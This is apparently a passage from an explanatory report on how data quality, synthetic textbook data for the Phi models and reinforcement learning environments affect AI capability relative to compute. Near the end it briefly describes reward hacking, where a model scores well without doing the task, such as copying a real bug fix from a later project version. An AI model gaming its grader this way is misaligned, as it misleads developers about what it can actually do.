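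The team then added more rules, including one that drops any page on which at most 12 percent of the lines end with a punctuation mark. They found this rule by comparing statistics for two versions of that 2013 snapshot, a better one deduplicated only within the snapshot and a worse one deduplicated across the whole archive. These rules reduced the total to 15 trillion tokens, which make up FineWeb.

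In the last step, Meta's Llama 3 model scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to look for school-level material. The team trained a much smaller model to predict those scores and ran it over all of FineWeb. The pages it scored 3 or higher became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb.

### The same budget with different text

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) set up a contest for comparing datasets. Entrants choose text from a pool of 240 trillion Common Crawl tokens and train a model on it with a fixed recipe at one of five compute budgets. The main score, Core, averages results on 22 tasks and runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect result. The organisers' own entry, DCLM-Baseline, filters pages with rules much like FineWeb's, then uses a simple classifier to keep the top 10 percent of those that remain.

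In each of these comparisons, the two models have the same size and read the same number of tokens:

| Change in the data | Parameters | Tokens read | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better text extraction | 1.4 billion | 29 billion | Core | 20.7 → 24.1 |
| Classifier added to the rules | 1.4 billion | 29 billion | Core | 27.5 → 30.2 |
| C4 → DCLM-Baseline | 1.4 billion | 29 billion | Core | 23.7 → 31.1 |
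| FineWeb → FineWeb-Edu | 1.7 billion | 350 billion | MMLU | 33 → 37 |
| FineWeb → FineWeb-Edu | 1.7 billion | 350 billion | ARC (school science) | 46 → 57 |
| FineWeb-Edu → DCLM-Baseline | 7 billion | 280 billion | MMLU | 37.3 → 50.8 |

This shows that data quality can change a model's abilities a lot while compute stays fixed. Guessing gets 25 percent on MMLU, so even the step from 33 to 37 raises the margin over chance by half. The gains don't seem to come from leaked test questions. When Li and colleagues removed the text in DCLM-Baseline that overlapped with MMLU, the score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

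It is harder to say what the classifier selects, because text that people would call high-quality does not always raise scores. Li and colleagues trained theirs to prefer pages that resemble answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 on Core with those examples, compared with 35.7 when the classifier used Wikipedia articles as its examples of good text. Adding books, Wikipedia and scientific papers to DCLM-Baseline lowered the average score of a smaller model.

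The tests are mostly short questions with short answers, and explanatory prose should help with those. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours pages about education and history over pages about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better than the FineWeb model at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting Reddit and most ordinary web text.

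*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, describes a method that ranks web pages by their similarity to practice questions from the benchmarks, then trains a classifier to apply the ranking to the whole pool. Across more than 500 models with budgets from $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP, the method gave a compute multiplier of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over the pool with no further selection. Models trained on data selected for the standard benchmarks did best on those benchmarks, but their broader abilities were somewhat weaker. Models trained on data selected for 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat the baselines on the standard ones, so the gain comes not only from tailoring the data to the tests being used.

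### When the clean text runs out

Li and colleagues tested whether datasets that work well at small training budgets also work well at larger ones. Across ten ways of selecting data, the scores of models with 2.8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.98 with those of models with 6.9 billion. For the smallest models, with about 400 million parameters, the correlation was still 0.84.

This result is reassuring about model size, but it is weak evidence about whether filtering helps when data is scarce. Larger runs in the contest get a larger pool, whereas the supply of web text does not grow when a developer buys more chips. At every scale, the contest's pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the model trains on. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1.6 percent of the pool, so there is always roughly enough filtered text to train the model without repeating any.

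At 20 tokens per parameter, $C \approx 6ND$ becomes $C \approx 0.3D^2$, which gives a rough estimate of the largest compute budget $C$ that a dataset of $D$ tokens can support without repeating text. The looser version of FineWeb-Edu in the table keeps pages that score at least 2. Its size comes from *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another filtered dataset.

| Dataset | Tokens | Largest budget for one pass (FLOP) |
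|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| FineWeb-Edu, looser | 5.4 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| DataComp-LM pool, unfiltered | 240 trillion | 2 × 10²⁸ |

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with less than twice GPT-3's compute uses up all of FineWeb-Edu. A developer who trains on 80 tokens per parameter uses up any given dataset with a quarter of the compute needed at 20. Once the filtered text runs out, developers must either repeat it or add lower-quality text.

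Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, worked through that choice for models that learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million captioned images. A popular filter keeps the tenth of them whose captions fit the pictures best, or 12.8 million. The compute budget is the number of images the model sees in training, counting repeats:

| Images seen | Passes through the filtered set | Passes through the whole pool | Better choice |
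|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 10 | 1 | Filtered, by 7.5 points |
| about 450 million | 35 | 3.5 | About equal |
| 640 million | 50 | 5 | Unfiltered |

Filtered images are more useful the first time the model sees them, but they lose value with each repeat, and the model repeats them ten times as often as it would the full pool. The team fitted a curve in which error falls as a power of the number of images seen. The exponent was 0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth, so fresh images from the best tenth reduce error much faster. The team let the exponent shrink by a constant fraction with each repeat. After about four passes, images from the best tenth were worth less than images from the fourth-best tenth that the model had not yet seen.

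A developer should therefore start adding lower-quality images long before the 35th pass, when using no filter becomes the better option. According to the team's fitted curves for one benchmark, based on a different ranking of the images, the best choice was the top 10 percent up to 100 million images seen, the top 20 percent up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that.

These numbers do not apply to language models. The image models learn by comparing each picture with many captions, so a dataset yields far more comparisons than it has images, and developers routinely train them for 30 or 40 passes over the data. Goyal and colleagues also warn that the crossover might come much later with a larger pool. But the general argument applies whenever repeated data loses value and the discarded data had some value.

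### Larger models can use worse text

The Apple researchers found that the best filter loosens as compute grows, even when the model never reads anything twice. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best filter keeps the top 3 percent of the pool at $10^{20}$ FLOP and the top 30 percent at $10^{23}$. A straight line between those points on logarithmic axes passes through about 12 percent at $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. At that budget, Li and colleagues found that keeping 10 percent beat keeping 15 or 20 for 7-billion-parameter models. So the two results agree, although one seems to favor strict filters and the other looser ones. The line would reach 100 percent at around $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, but I would not rely much on a line through two points.

 

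Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filtering when compute is plentiful but data is scarce. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the DataComp-LM pool and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for many passes and compared the lowest loss that training on each could achieve, regardless of the compute used.

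With a model of 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions stayed ahead of the raw text however long training lasted. With 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually beat all five. It went from the worst of the six datasets at low budgets to the best at high budgets. The test text was cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbooks, so the raw text's lead did not come from resembling the test text.

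The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so its poor result is unsurprising. The result for the mildest filter is more informative. That filter removes pages with fewer than two common English words such as "the" or "and", about half of the sample, yet the larger models did better when those pages were kept.

The team then added deliberately bad text. Large models learned almost as well with strings of random letters mixed in. Web pages with their words in random order made the smallest model worse, but at 330 million parameters most of the mixtures eventually gave better results than the original sample. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, and a large model can apparently learn this without also learning to write scrambled sentences, while a small one lacks the spare capacity.

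To estimate when this would matter, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to the full pool of 240 trillion. They predict that from about $10^{30}$ FLOP, no filter could beat a standard set of rules on that pool. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, going from $10^{27}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOP would take a little over four years. The full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample, so the date could be much earlier or later. Until then, filtering still helps, but the best filter becomes looser as training runs grow, so a multiplier measured with a strict filter on small models will overstate the gain for frontier models.

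### A quality term for the scaling law

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a term for quality to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N,D,Q) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}}$$

$Q$ is 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as the data gets worse. To vary it, they treated samples from C4 as clean and spoiled some of them by replacing half of the tokens with random ones. Spoiling a quarter of the samples gave a $Q$ of 0.75. They trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens at seven levels of quality, and found that both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were about 0.40. For an English-to-German translation model, where they blanked out tokens instead of replacing them, $\beta$ was 0.25 and $\gamma$ was 0.17.

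The paper interprets the low values of $\gamma$ as a sign that models tolerate noise well, because theory had suggested a value of at least 1. But the theoretical exponent describes how the effective number of tokens shrinks as $Q$ falls, while $\gamma$ describes how the loss changes. Since $D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma} = (D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta})^{\beta}$, the exponent to compare with theory is $\gamma/\beta$, which is about 1.0 for the language model and 0.7 for translation.

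For the language model, training on 10 billion tokens with a quarter of the samples spoiled works about as well as training on 7.5 billion clean tokens. The spoiled samples neither help nor hurt much, so deleting them would leave the loss about the same and save a quarter of the compute.

Filtering real data is harder than this because it mostly means choosing between kinds of meaningful text, such as a biology lesson and a hotel listing, and which is better depends on the test. A single number for the whole dataset cannot express that. The scale also can't score any dataset above C4, which gets a 1 by assumption, even though DCLM-Baseline beats C4 by more than 7 points on Core with the same model and budget.

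The formula also treats noise as having the same effect at every model size. Subramanyam and colleagues used only one size for each task, so they could not have noticed a difference, but the experiment with shuffled pages showed that the same bad text can hurt a small model and help a larger one. They also trained their language models for only one pass over each dataset, so the formula does not account for the harm from repeating a small clean set. The formula describes random damage to text well, but it is a poor guide to how strictly a developer should filter web data.

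### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also filter training data to take an ability away. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps, and planned to publish the model's parameters for anyone to download by 4 November. To limit misuse, it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's test of how well models exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released model and 33.3 percent for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

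The drop from 90.5 to 81 percent is the useful comparison because the two versions are closely matched. It shows that the composition of the data affects a specific ability in a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters, far larger than any in the filtering experiments. The share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent, which is a substantial effect.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with substantially more compute used for post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas. The rise from Kimi K3's 33.3 percent therefore reflects both more compute and new data, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects. The released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the unrestricted version gained over Kimi K3, so most of the improvement in hacking did not depend on the material that Moonshot removed.

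General programming skill probably explains much of that. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related data from reinforcement learning and from mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, but kept general coding tasks. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one. The model also started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so the experiment did not test a model that had never read about security. Removing the data from pre-training onwards might have lowered the score by far more than 9.5 points. Maier notes that the announcement gives no details of the training data or the compute, so the lost points cannot be converted into a compute multiplier.

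## Do small models trained on textbook-style data show that data can replace compute?

Microsoft's researchers went beyond filtering existing text with Phi, a family of small language models trained partly on textbooks and exercises that larger models had written. Phi models matched far larger ones on several standard tests, which made Phi the best-known example for people, such as Beren Millidge, who think that forecasts neglect data.

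### phi-1

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues introduced phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes short Python programs, in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). They argued that most public code is poor teaching material. Many files make sense only alongside other files, or only set constants and lay out menus, and the instructive steps are often buried in badly documented functions.

The team started with 35 billion tokens of public Python code and programming questions. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for how much they would teach a beginner, and a classifier trained on those ratings selected about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks. A model given the same request repeatedly tends to produce nearly the same textbook, so the team varied the topic and the intended reader. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 short exercises, totaling 180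 million tokens. Each exercise contains a function's name, a description of what it should do, and then its code.

phi-1 read the filtered code and the textbooks about eight times, a little over 50 billion tokens in total, and then trained on the exercises. The main run took eight Nvidia A100 chips just under four days, and the exercises added seven hours. The team's main test was HumanEval, 164 problems in which a model has to write a function from its description. These are the first-attempt scores of phi-1 and some larger models of the time:

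| Model | Released | Parameters | Dataset (tokens) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | July 2021 | 12 billion | 100 billion | 28.8% |
| CodeGen-Mono | March 2022 | 16.1 billion | 577 billion | 29.3% |
| PaLM-Coder | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 35.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 175 billion | not given | 47% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not given | not given | 67% |
| StarCoder | May 2023 | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 33.6% |
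| WizardCoder | June 2023 | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 57.3% |
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | 50.6% |

Phi-1's pre-training took about $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP by the rule $C \approx 6ND$. StarCoder's took roughly 230 times as much, assuming one pass through its dataset, yet it solved only a third of the problems. Part of that gap reflects specialisation, since phi-1 was trained to write only Python, while StarCoder was trained on many programming languages.

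A smaller, 350-million-parameter version of phi-1 gives a better idea of which data mattered. Trained on the unfiltered code, it levelled off at 12 percent on HumanEval, even after 200 billion tokens. The filtered code raised its score to 18 percent with less training, adding the textbooks raised it to 20, and the exercises then raised it to 45. The exercises, which have exactly the same format as HumanEval problems, also brought the biggest gain in the full-sized model, from 29 to 51 percent, although they were by far the smallest dataset.

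### From phi-1.5 to phi-4

The group extended the method from code to ordinary language with phi-1.5, described in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), and then with phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) covers models of 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained on heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text. The smallest, phi-3-mini, scored 68.8 percent on MMLU, compared with 71.4 percent for GPT-3.5. It ran on an iPhone 14 after being compressed to 1.8 gigabytes.

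*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, December 2024) presented phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model with almost the same design as the largest phi-3 model. The team generated about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text for its training, nearly always starting from something a person had written. One procedure turns a chain of reasoning from a scientific paper into a question with an answer, and another writes an instruction that an existing piece of code would fulfil. To find questions of useful difficulty, the team had a model answer each one several times, then discarded the questions on which all the answers agreed and those on which none did.

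phi-4 scored 84.8 on MMLU, up from 77.9 for the phi-3 model of the same size, and 80.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, up from 44.6. Better data probably explains much of this, but phi-4 also read about 10 trillion tokens, twice as many as its predecessor, and had more elaborate post-training. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the run occupied 1,920 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 21 days. That is about $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, more than twice what GPT-3 took and some 2,000 times what phi-1 took eighteen months earlier. So even in the family best known for replacing compute with data, compute grew enormously.

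Microsoft has since added variants such as the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), an October review, lists Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning alongside MAI-Thinking-1, a 2026 model from the Microsoft AI division. In June, *PACUTE* (2026) tested how well language models handle the parts of Filipino words. Its Phi models were phi-4 and Phi-4-mini, and it also tested Google's newer Gemma 4 models, which have 5 to 31 billion parameters.

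By then the recipe had spread well beyond Microsoft. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which credits Phi as a forerunner, is a public collection of 191 billion synthetic science and mathematics tokens for training small models. When the small model gets a question wrong, a larger one identifies the likely misunderstanding and writes an explanation to correct it. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) argues for organising synthetic textbooks as whole books. Small models in 2026 are therefore commonly trained on text written by larger ones. Nvidia used phi-4 itself to write mathematical dialogues for one of its own small models, as *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes.

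### Practice that resembles the test

High scores mean less if the training data contained the test questions, or close relatives of them. Gunasekar's team checked for plain copying by searching for runs of 13 words that HumanEval shared with the exercises. They found four matches, all of them coincidences. They then removed every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem in meaning and program structure, even loosely, which cost them 354,000 of the 880,000. After retraining on the rest, phi-1 scored 45.1 percent, still more than StarCoder with a helpful prompt:

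| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1, retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 with a similar exercise | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 48 without one | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that leaked questions do not explain phi-1's performance, and the last row supports that conclusion. But the rows above it show that phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder comes from problems that resemble the exercises it was trained on. On the other 48 problems, phi-1 solved 14 and StarCoder solved 15.

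A separate check gave a similar result. Colleagues who had not seen the exercises wrote 50 deliberately odd problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder 51. The paper calls phi-1's score significantly higher, but a one-point gap on 50 problems is too small to support that claim, and phi-1 had led by 17 points on HumanEval. Even without a clear lead, phi-1's result is impressive, because on problems it had not been trained on, it matched a model that had used over 200 times as much compute.

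Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested the later Phi models and dozens of others. They created GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8k, the public set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Paid writers, working without help from language models, each saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other workers solved every problem independently, and the team discarded those on which the answers differed. It then chose 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because large numbers are harder for models.

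The two sets seem to be well matched. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. In fifteen minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. A model that does clearly worse on GSM1k has therefore probably gained something from the public test that does not carry over to new problems.

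| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5 |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6 |
| phi-3-mini | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4 |
| phi-3-mini, long-text version | 75.7% | 74.6% | 1 |
| phi-3-medium | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2 |
| phi-3-medium, long-text version | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 55.2% | 54.4% | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1 |

When the prompt's worked examples came from GSM8k, all six Phi models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, which is hard to attribute to chance. The largest drop of any model in the study was 8 points. When the worked examples came from elsewhere, the Phi models' average drop shrank from 3.8 points to 2.3, and one of them scored slightly higher on the new problems.

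Copied questions are probably only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues found that scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, a sign of having seen it, but the link was loose. One of the models with the largest drops, which was trained on synthetic data, showed little sign of having seen the text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also collect data similar to a benchmark, or choose among versions of a model by their scores on it. Developers who generate synthetic exercises can easily produce data similar to a benchmark, even by accident.

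Most of the achievement remains after a drop of a few points. phi-2 solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2, which has 26 times as many parameters.

Abdin's team tested phi-4 on the November 2024 papers of the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. These papers did not exist when the team collected the training data, and the team looked at the results only after fixing the training settings. All three candidates for the final model averaged more than 89 points out of 150, where leaving every question blank earns 37.5, and phi-4 scored higher than much larger models. Phi-4 can't have memorised the questions, although years of published AMC papers would have given it many similar ones to train on.

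### The teacher's compute

phi-1 looks cheap partly because its training compute leaves out GPT-3.5, the teacher in this case of distillation. If GPT-3.5 took at least as much compute to train as GPT-3, the teacher cost about 800 times as much as the student. Writing the synthetic text would have added roughly as much compute again as phi-1's own pre-training, assuming that GPT-3.5 has the 175 billion parameters the Phi team lists.

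A teacher model's text is worth more per token than most human writing, plausibly because another model can follow it more easily. The teacher writes each token based on the ones before it. Abdin and colleagues contrast this with a mathematician who writes the final answer before the argument. A model reading from left to right has to predict that answer before seeing any of the steps, and learns little from failing. They also suggest that a student model can more easily recall facts from a web forum in a conversation if it has read them in a conversational style.

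The teacher model still takes compute to train. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that distillation doesn't fit the usual picture of effective compute. Suppose you plot capability against training compute, and the largest model anyone has trained used $10^{25}$ FLOP. An ordinary software improvement shifts the whole curve to the left, so training with $10^{25}$ FLOP now reaches a higher level of capability. Distillation also shifts the curve to the left for small models, but it needs a stronger model to copy, and no stronger model exists at the top of the curve. It therefore reduces the compute needed to reach existing levels of capability without raising the highest level.

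Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher model depends on what you want to know. A company that needs a cheap coding assistant can leave out GPT-3.5's training compute, because OpenAI has already paid for it and many student models can use the same teacher. A forecaster who wants to know when a new ability will first appear has to include it, because the textbooks would not exist without the teacher.

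phi-4 complicates Ho's argument, because on two tests it beat GPT-4o, the model that Abdin's team calls its teacher. The table includes Qwen 2.5, an Alibaba model of the same size as phi-4, for comparison:

| Test | phi-4 | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.8 | 79.9 | 88.1 |
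| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.6 | 72.1 | 90.6 |
| PhiBench (the team's own questions) | 56.2 | 49.8 | 72.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 63.0 | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.0 | 5.4 | 39.4 |

A student model can outperform its teacher if someone filters out the teacher's bad outputs. Abdin's team ran much of the synthetic code to check that it worked. When the team had no reliable answer to a question, it used the most common answer from several attempts, which is right more often than a single attempt as long as the wrong answers vary. Training on the selected answers teaches the student to match the teacher's better attempts on its first try.

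The team also searched for the single tokens that determine whether a solution succeeds. It took a solution to a problem with a known answer, had the model finish it many times from different points, and noted where the share of correct endings jumped or fell. It then trained phi-4 to prefer the better token at each of those points. A second stage used GPT-4o as a judge. Together, the two stages raised phi-4's GPQA score from 47.3 to 56.1. Its lead over GPT-4o on that test therefore came from the last part of post-training, after it had been trained on all the synthetic lessons.

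So phi-4 did more than copy, at least where the answers could be checked. This is a real but narrow exception to the idea that a student can't exceed its teacher. GPT-4o scored higher on the other 11 of the 13 tests the team reported. It led by 16 points on PhiBench, whose questions the team wrote and used to guide phi-4's development.

By then, models could already do better at mathematics than GPT-4o. QwQ, an Alibaba model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, averaged 124.5 on the same AMC tests, far above phi-4. It has more than twice as many parameters as phi-4 and used four times as many tokens per answer, so it took much more compute to run.

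### Good reasoning, poor recall

The Phi models are much better at reasoning than at remembering facts. phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 78.0 on MMLU, compared with 61.7 for Mistral 7B, which is half its size. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Mistral 7B was slightly ahead, 75.2 to 73.9. The 3.8-billion-parameter phi-3-mini beat GPT-3.5 on GSM8k, 82.5 to 78.1, but trailed it on TriviaQA, 64.0 to 85.8.

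Phi-3's weakness at recalling facts is partly deliberate. *Phi-3 Technical Report* explains that the team removed facts such as the result of a particular football match to leave more of the model's capacity for reasoning. That choice raised scores on tests of reasoning and lowered them on tests of memory, so the apparent compute saving depends heavily on the test.

To measure this trade-off, Abdin's team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone. It scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA than phi-3-medium, which was also trained on ordinary web pages. Replacing half of the data with web pages rewritten by a model narrowed the TriviaQA gap to 7.7 points. For phi-4, the team settled on a mixture of 40 percent synthetic text, 15 percent web pages and 15 percent rewritten web pages. The rest was code, academic papers, books and similar sources.

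When data is scarce, synthetic text has the advantage that models can benefit from many passes over it. In smaller experiments, models trained on the same synthetic text 12 times did better on MMLU than models trained on it four times that filled the rest of their training with fresh web pages. phi-4 made almost 14 passes over its main synthetic collection. But the synthetic data suits a test like MMLU, and the experiment with synthetic data alone shows what fresh web pages add.

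phi-4's score of 3.0 on SimpleQA looks disastrous beside GPT-4o's 39.4, but it exaggerates the weakness of the data. The team trained phi-4 to decline questions it could not answer, which cost it some lucky guesses. Size matters too. Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters scored only 5.4, and even its 72-billion-parameter version reached just 10.2. A search engine could supply many of the missing facts, though Abdin's team warns that phi-4 would still sometimes invent things, such as a biography for a person who doesn't exist.

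phi-4's weakness at following instructions is harder to attribute to its size, because Qwen 2.5 scores almost 16 points higher at the same size. phi-4 often fails to keep to a required table or list format. The team attributes this partly to synthetic data that concentrated on questions and reasoning, and expects that more synthetic data aimed at instructions would fix it. That may well work, but someone would have to notice each weakness and commission data for it. phi-1 was similarly brittle, and did much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes.

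Training on short exercises may also improve a model's performance on other tasks. After such training, phi-1 got better at using Pygame and Tkinter, Python tools for making games and windows, although the exercises did not contain them. Gunasekar's team thinks the exercises helped the model organise what it had already learned from the filtered code. The evidence is a handful of examples, so it is suggestive at best.

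### Cheaper copies of known abilities

The phi models are good evidence that better data can sharply reduce the compute needed to match the ability of an existing larger model. On the tests of unfamiliar problems, phi-1 matched StarCoder with less than a hundredth of its training compute, and phi-2 came close to a model with 26 times its parameters. Leaked or familiar questions account for some of these results, but not all. The compute saving is largest for skills that a textbook can teach, and small or negative for obscure facts.

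It is less clear how much of the saving would carry over to a larger model. The phi-3 team found that some scores rose much less between 7 and 14 billion parameters than between 3.8 and 7 billion. The team suspected that a data mixture tuned for small models no longer suited the larger one. That fits the filtering experiments, where larger models did better with looser filters.

The Phi models are weak evidence that data can replace compute at the frontier. None of them was the most capable model of its time, and all of them depended on text from models that had cost far more to train. A frontier developer can similarly train a public model on the outputs of a larger private one, but someone still has to train the larger model first. Ho thinks OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5 in this way. Of the Phi results, only phi-4's lead over GPT-4o in science and mathematics is relevant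 to the frontier, and that lead depended on checking answers as well as copying them.

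## Are reinforcement learning environments a separate source of progress?

phi-4 did better than its teacher only on tests where someone could check the answers. Reinforcement learning makes a whole stage of training out of such checks, with an automatic grader to score the model's attempts at each task. Developers have to build or buy the tasks, much as they have to collect text for pre-training. If a developer with better tasks gets a better model from the same chips, then a forecast based on compute has left out a second kind of data.

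### One training step

An environment consists of a task, a starting state, a set of tools and a grader. In a typical coding environment, the task is to fix a bug, and the starting state is a copy of a software project from before the fix. The tools let the model read files, edit them and run programs, and the grader runs the project's tests. Barber and Denain describe several other environments in a 2026 Epoch AI explainer, for which they gathered answers from 18 people in the industry. In a copy of Airbnb's website, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. In a copy of Excel, it might have to build a table of revenue by region.

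Suppose the bug makes a calendar program skip 29 February. The model makes eight separate attempts from the same starting state. In each one it reads some of the code, writes a fix and tries it out, which may take tens of thousands of tokens. The grader then checks that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass, and that the tests that passed before still do. Say two attempts succeed and score 1, while the other six score 0.

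GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for its R1 model, compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The grade doesn't show which line of the fix mattered, but the method works because helpful steps appear more often in successful attempts, and this difference adds up over thousands of tasks.

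If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For a task that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}$$

A model that solves a task 2 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of at least one success in 8 attempts and a 73 percent chance in 64. This fits what Barber and Denain heard from people who build tasks. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time.

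Even a well-chosen reinforcement learning task gives a model little information per token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that pre-training provides a token's worth of information for every token, while a checkable task may take thousands or even millions of tokens to produce a grade. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, when both results are equally likely, and only 0.14 bits on average when the model succeeds 2 percent of the time. The same compute can therefore teach a model several times as much, or nothing, depending on how well the tasks match its ability.

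The grader also has to be right. Models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a badly prepared coding environment, for example, the model can look up a later version of the project and copy the real fix. GRPO would reinforce the copying as strongly as it reinforces a fix the model wrote itself. Reward hacking was the main quality concern among Barber and Denain's interviewees, and one founder said making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision.

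### Counting tasks and counting compute

A rough formula shows how the supply of tasks and the compute spent on them can come apart. If the model learns from every attempt, then

$$C_{RL} \approx 8N \times T \times R \times G \times \ell$$

$N$ is again the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of tasks, $R$ is the number of times training returns to each task, $G$ is the number of attempts each time, and $\ell$ is the number of tokens per attempt. The factor of eight is the two operations per parameter needed to generate each token plus the six needed to learn from it, as in pre-training.

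Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters goes through a set of 10,000 tasks five times, making 64 attempts at each task per pass and using 50,000 tokens per attempt. That is 3.2 million attempts, or 160 billion tokens, and takes about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. To use ten times as much compute, a developer could collect 100,000 tasks, keep the original tasks and make 640 attempts at each per pass, or make each attempt ten times as long. All three options use the same compute, but only the first needs new data.

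More attempts can partly make up for missing tasks. If a model solves a task once in a thousand tries, 64 attempts will include a success only 6 percent of the time, while 640 attempts will include one 47 percent of the time. Extra compute therefore makes some very hard tasks usable for training. It doesn't help with tasks the model has already mastered, which make up more of a fixed collection as training goes on. How quickly this happens depends on the collection, which is why one researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain wanted tasks that rise smoothly in difficulty.

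The number of environments is a poor measure of supply, partly because people count them differently. One copy of Excel can hold hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts each task with its own grader as an environment. He adds that a new task is much use only if it differs enough from the others. A model would learn very little from ten thousand variations on the calendar bug.

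### From DeepSeek-R1 to generated environments

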